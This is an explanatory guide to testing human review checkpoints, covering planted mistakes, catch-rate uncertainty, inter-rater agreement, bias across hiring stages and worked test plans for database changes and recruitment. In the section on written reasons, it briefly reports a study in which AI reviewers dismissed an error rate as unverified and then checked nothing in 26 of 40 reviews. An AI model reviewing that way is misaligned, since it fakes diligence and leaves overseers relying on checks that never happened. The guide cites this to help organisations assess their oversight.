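If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A common approximation for this range is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed catch rate and n is the number of planted mistakes. Here it gives 50% plus or minus 22 percentage points. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many mistakes.

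| Planted | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

Small tests are therefore poor at showing improvement. If reviewers catch 10 of 20 mistakes before the company redesigns the approval screen and 14 of 20 after, the increase could easily be due to chance. Small tests are also poor at ranking reviewers. Among reviewers who each catch half of all mistakes in the long run, about 13% would catch seven or fewer in a test of 20.

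An organisation can also use the catch rate to estimate roughly how many real mistakes got through. Suppose reviewers stopped six real mistakes during the test. If they catch half of all mistakes, they probably missed about six more. If the true rate is between 30% and 70%, they missed between 3 and 14. This assumes that the planted mistakes were as hard to catch as the real ones, which can't be confirmed from the catch rate itself. Catch rates varied widely between defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, so planting 20 versions of one mistake would give a misleadingly precise estimate.

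An organisation can also estimate the error rate by independently checking approved work, but finding no mistakes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the standard rule that after *k* checks with no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *k*. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 300 approved changes can be fairly confident only that fewer than 1% are faulty.

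### Testing without a right answer

In hiring, the software often proposes rejecting an applicant. A recruiter catches a mistake by reinstating someone the software wrongly marked for rejection. A false rejection here means that the recruiter overruled the software when it was right.

The employer can plant fictitious applications that plainly meet every requirement but have a low score. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise, which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. Fictitious applications take recruiters' time and could displace real applicants from a shortlist. The employer should use invented people, not copies of real CVs, and remove them before anyone receives a rejection or an invitation. Their contact details should lead to the person running the test, in case a recruiter calls.

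To find less obvious mistakes, a second recruiter can read a random sample of applications without seeing the score or the first recruiter's decision. This is a form of parallel review that the EDPS recommends.

The employer should not simply count how often the recruiters agree. If both reject 94 of every 100 applicants, they would agree on about 89% by chance (0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

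kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is only about 0.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A disagreement also doesn't show who was wrong, so someone who knows the job should judge the disputed applications without knowing who made which decision.

The organisation can also compare both recruiters' decisions with the software's. If the recruiter who saw the scores agrees with the software far more often than the one who didn't, the scores are probably influencing decisions. That influence could be good or bad, so the expert still needs to judge the disputed cases.

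Checking applicants one at a time can miss bias that appears only across many of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but an employer has to define unfairness before it can count misses. It can start by comparing selection rates between groups. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for the customer service job.

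| Stage | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software shortlists 60 | 24 of 500 | 36 of 500 | 0.67 |
| Recruiter invites 30 of them | 13 of 24 | 17 of 36 | 1.15 |
| Whole process | 13 of 500 | 17 of 500 | 0.76 |

The recruiter selects women from the shortlist at a higher rate, but this does not make up for the software's earlier choices. An employer that examined only the recruiter's decisions would miss the problem. One vacancy is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a shortlist at least this uneven about one time in seven. The employer should combine data from similar vacancies and then investigate whether job-related differences explain any gap that remains.

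### Time, clicks and written reasons

Ordinary records can help explain why reviewers missed something, but they can't replace the catch rate.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the evidence | People can leave a page open, or take longer because they are confused |
| Material opened | Whether the reviewer could have seen the problem | People can open a file without reading or understanding it |
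| Reasons recorded | Whether the decision refers to facts about the case | People can paste a stock phrase or ask an AI tool to write one |
| Later reversals | Approved mistakes that somebody noticed | Unnoticed mistakes leave no record, and plans can change for other reasons |

Keyboard activity is particularly easy to misread. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were not typing for about 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Typing speed, cursor movement and heart measurements did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements were unreliable. Software that flags inactive reviewers could therefore flag the most careful ones.

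Written reasons can also sound more careful than the review was. Lijo tested AI reviewers whose job was to check figures in business briefs. Their instructions understated how often the drafts were wrong and told them to treat that error rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The result matters to organisations that use AI for part of the review, but it doesn't show how people behave.

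To track later reversals, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how serious each defect was and whether someone found it during review, before release or after release. Finding more of the defects at later stages would be a warning even if the total number stayed the same. Employers have no close equivalent for rejected applicants.

### Monitoring reviewers without losing their trust

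Testing a checkpoint produces personal data about its reviewers. The organisation should tell them that it plants mistakes, what it records, who sees the results and how long it keeps them. It doesn't have to reveal which cases contain the mistakes. It should collect only what it needs, which rules out webcams and keystroke logs for most purposes.

Individual results vary too much by chance to be a good basis for pay or discipline, but they are useful for private feedback. A low catch rate may also result from an impossible workload. If someone misses a critical alert, for example, the EDPS suggests asking why the system produced an unmanageable number of alerts. It also recommends involving workers' representatives in designing AI systems, which could include agreeing the rules for these tests.

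Planted mistakes create a risk that a reviewer will assume a real dangerous command is a test. The organisation should tell reviewers to treat every case as real, and should never penalise them for stopping one that turns out to be planted.

### A test for database changes

The address migration happens only once, so the online shop should test how it reviews database changes in general. If it reviews 400 real changes in three months, it could add 20 faulty ones, such as scripts that delete a column too early, put cities in the postcode column or skip customers with foreign addresses. That is about one in 20 changes, which is more often than ideal, but at one in 100, it would take more than a year to include 20 faulty changes.

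The shop could submit ten of the 20 faulty changes before the automated review, to test the whole process, and send the other ten straight to the human reviewers. The second ten would give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If the shop wants a more precise one, it should send all 20 to the reviewers in the first test and examine the whole process in the next. A database specialist also checks the real changes that reviewers rejected, to estimate how often they stop good work.

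The shop should set its target before the test. Missing customer data is serious, so suppose it wants reviewers to catch at least 90% of these mistakes. If they catch 14 or fewer of the 20, it should redesign the checkpoint, because reviewers who met the target would do that badly only about once in 90 tests. Even if they catch 18, their true rate could still be about 70%, so the shop would need to keep testing.

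The records should guide the redesign, because they can show whether reviewers never opened the scripts or read them and missed the mistakes.

Removing the checkpoint is a separate decision, which depends on what it prevents and how much time it takes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing 400 changes takes 100 hours. If people stop only one real mistake that the automated checks would have missed, the review is worthwhile only if that mistake would have done more harm than losing 100 hours of work. That could be true of a lost table of addresses, but not of a misaligned address label.

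For routine, reversible changes, the shop could randomly skip human approval for half of them and have an auditor examine both groups without knowing which is which. Lijo gives a way to weigh the time saved against the extra defects. If a faster process saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra defect adds less than 600 minutes of work. The shop should not run this experiment on scripts that delete live data. If reviewers fail that test, it should keep the scripts from running until it has a better safeguard.

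### A test for the customer service job

The employer could run its test over four similar vacancies, with five low-scored fictitious applications in each. For each vacancy, a second recruiter would also read a random 100 of the applications marked for rejection, without seeing their scores. This would add just over eight hours of work per vacancy. The employer would not send any rejections until it had the results.

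| Result | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Recruiters left some applications unopened | Stop describing those rejections as human decisions |
| Recruiters reinstated 14 or fewer of the 20 fictitious candidates | Redesign the review, for example by hiding scores until recruiters have made a first judgement |
| The second review found more than three clearly wrong rejections in 100 | Read the remaining applications before rejecting anyone |
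| The software shortlists one group less often across several vacancies, with no job-related explanation | Correct or withdraw the tool |

An employer can judge whether human review is worth keeping by looking at cases where recruiters overruled the software. An expert compares the two decisions without knowing who made which. If, across a large sample, the expert prefers the software's decisions at least as often as the recruiters', overruling the software is not improving the choices, and the employer should redesign or remove the checkpoint. Removing it would make rejections solely automated, which the UK allows with safeguards and the EU generally prohibits.
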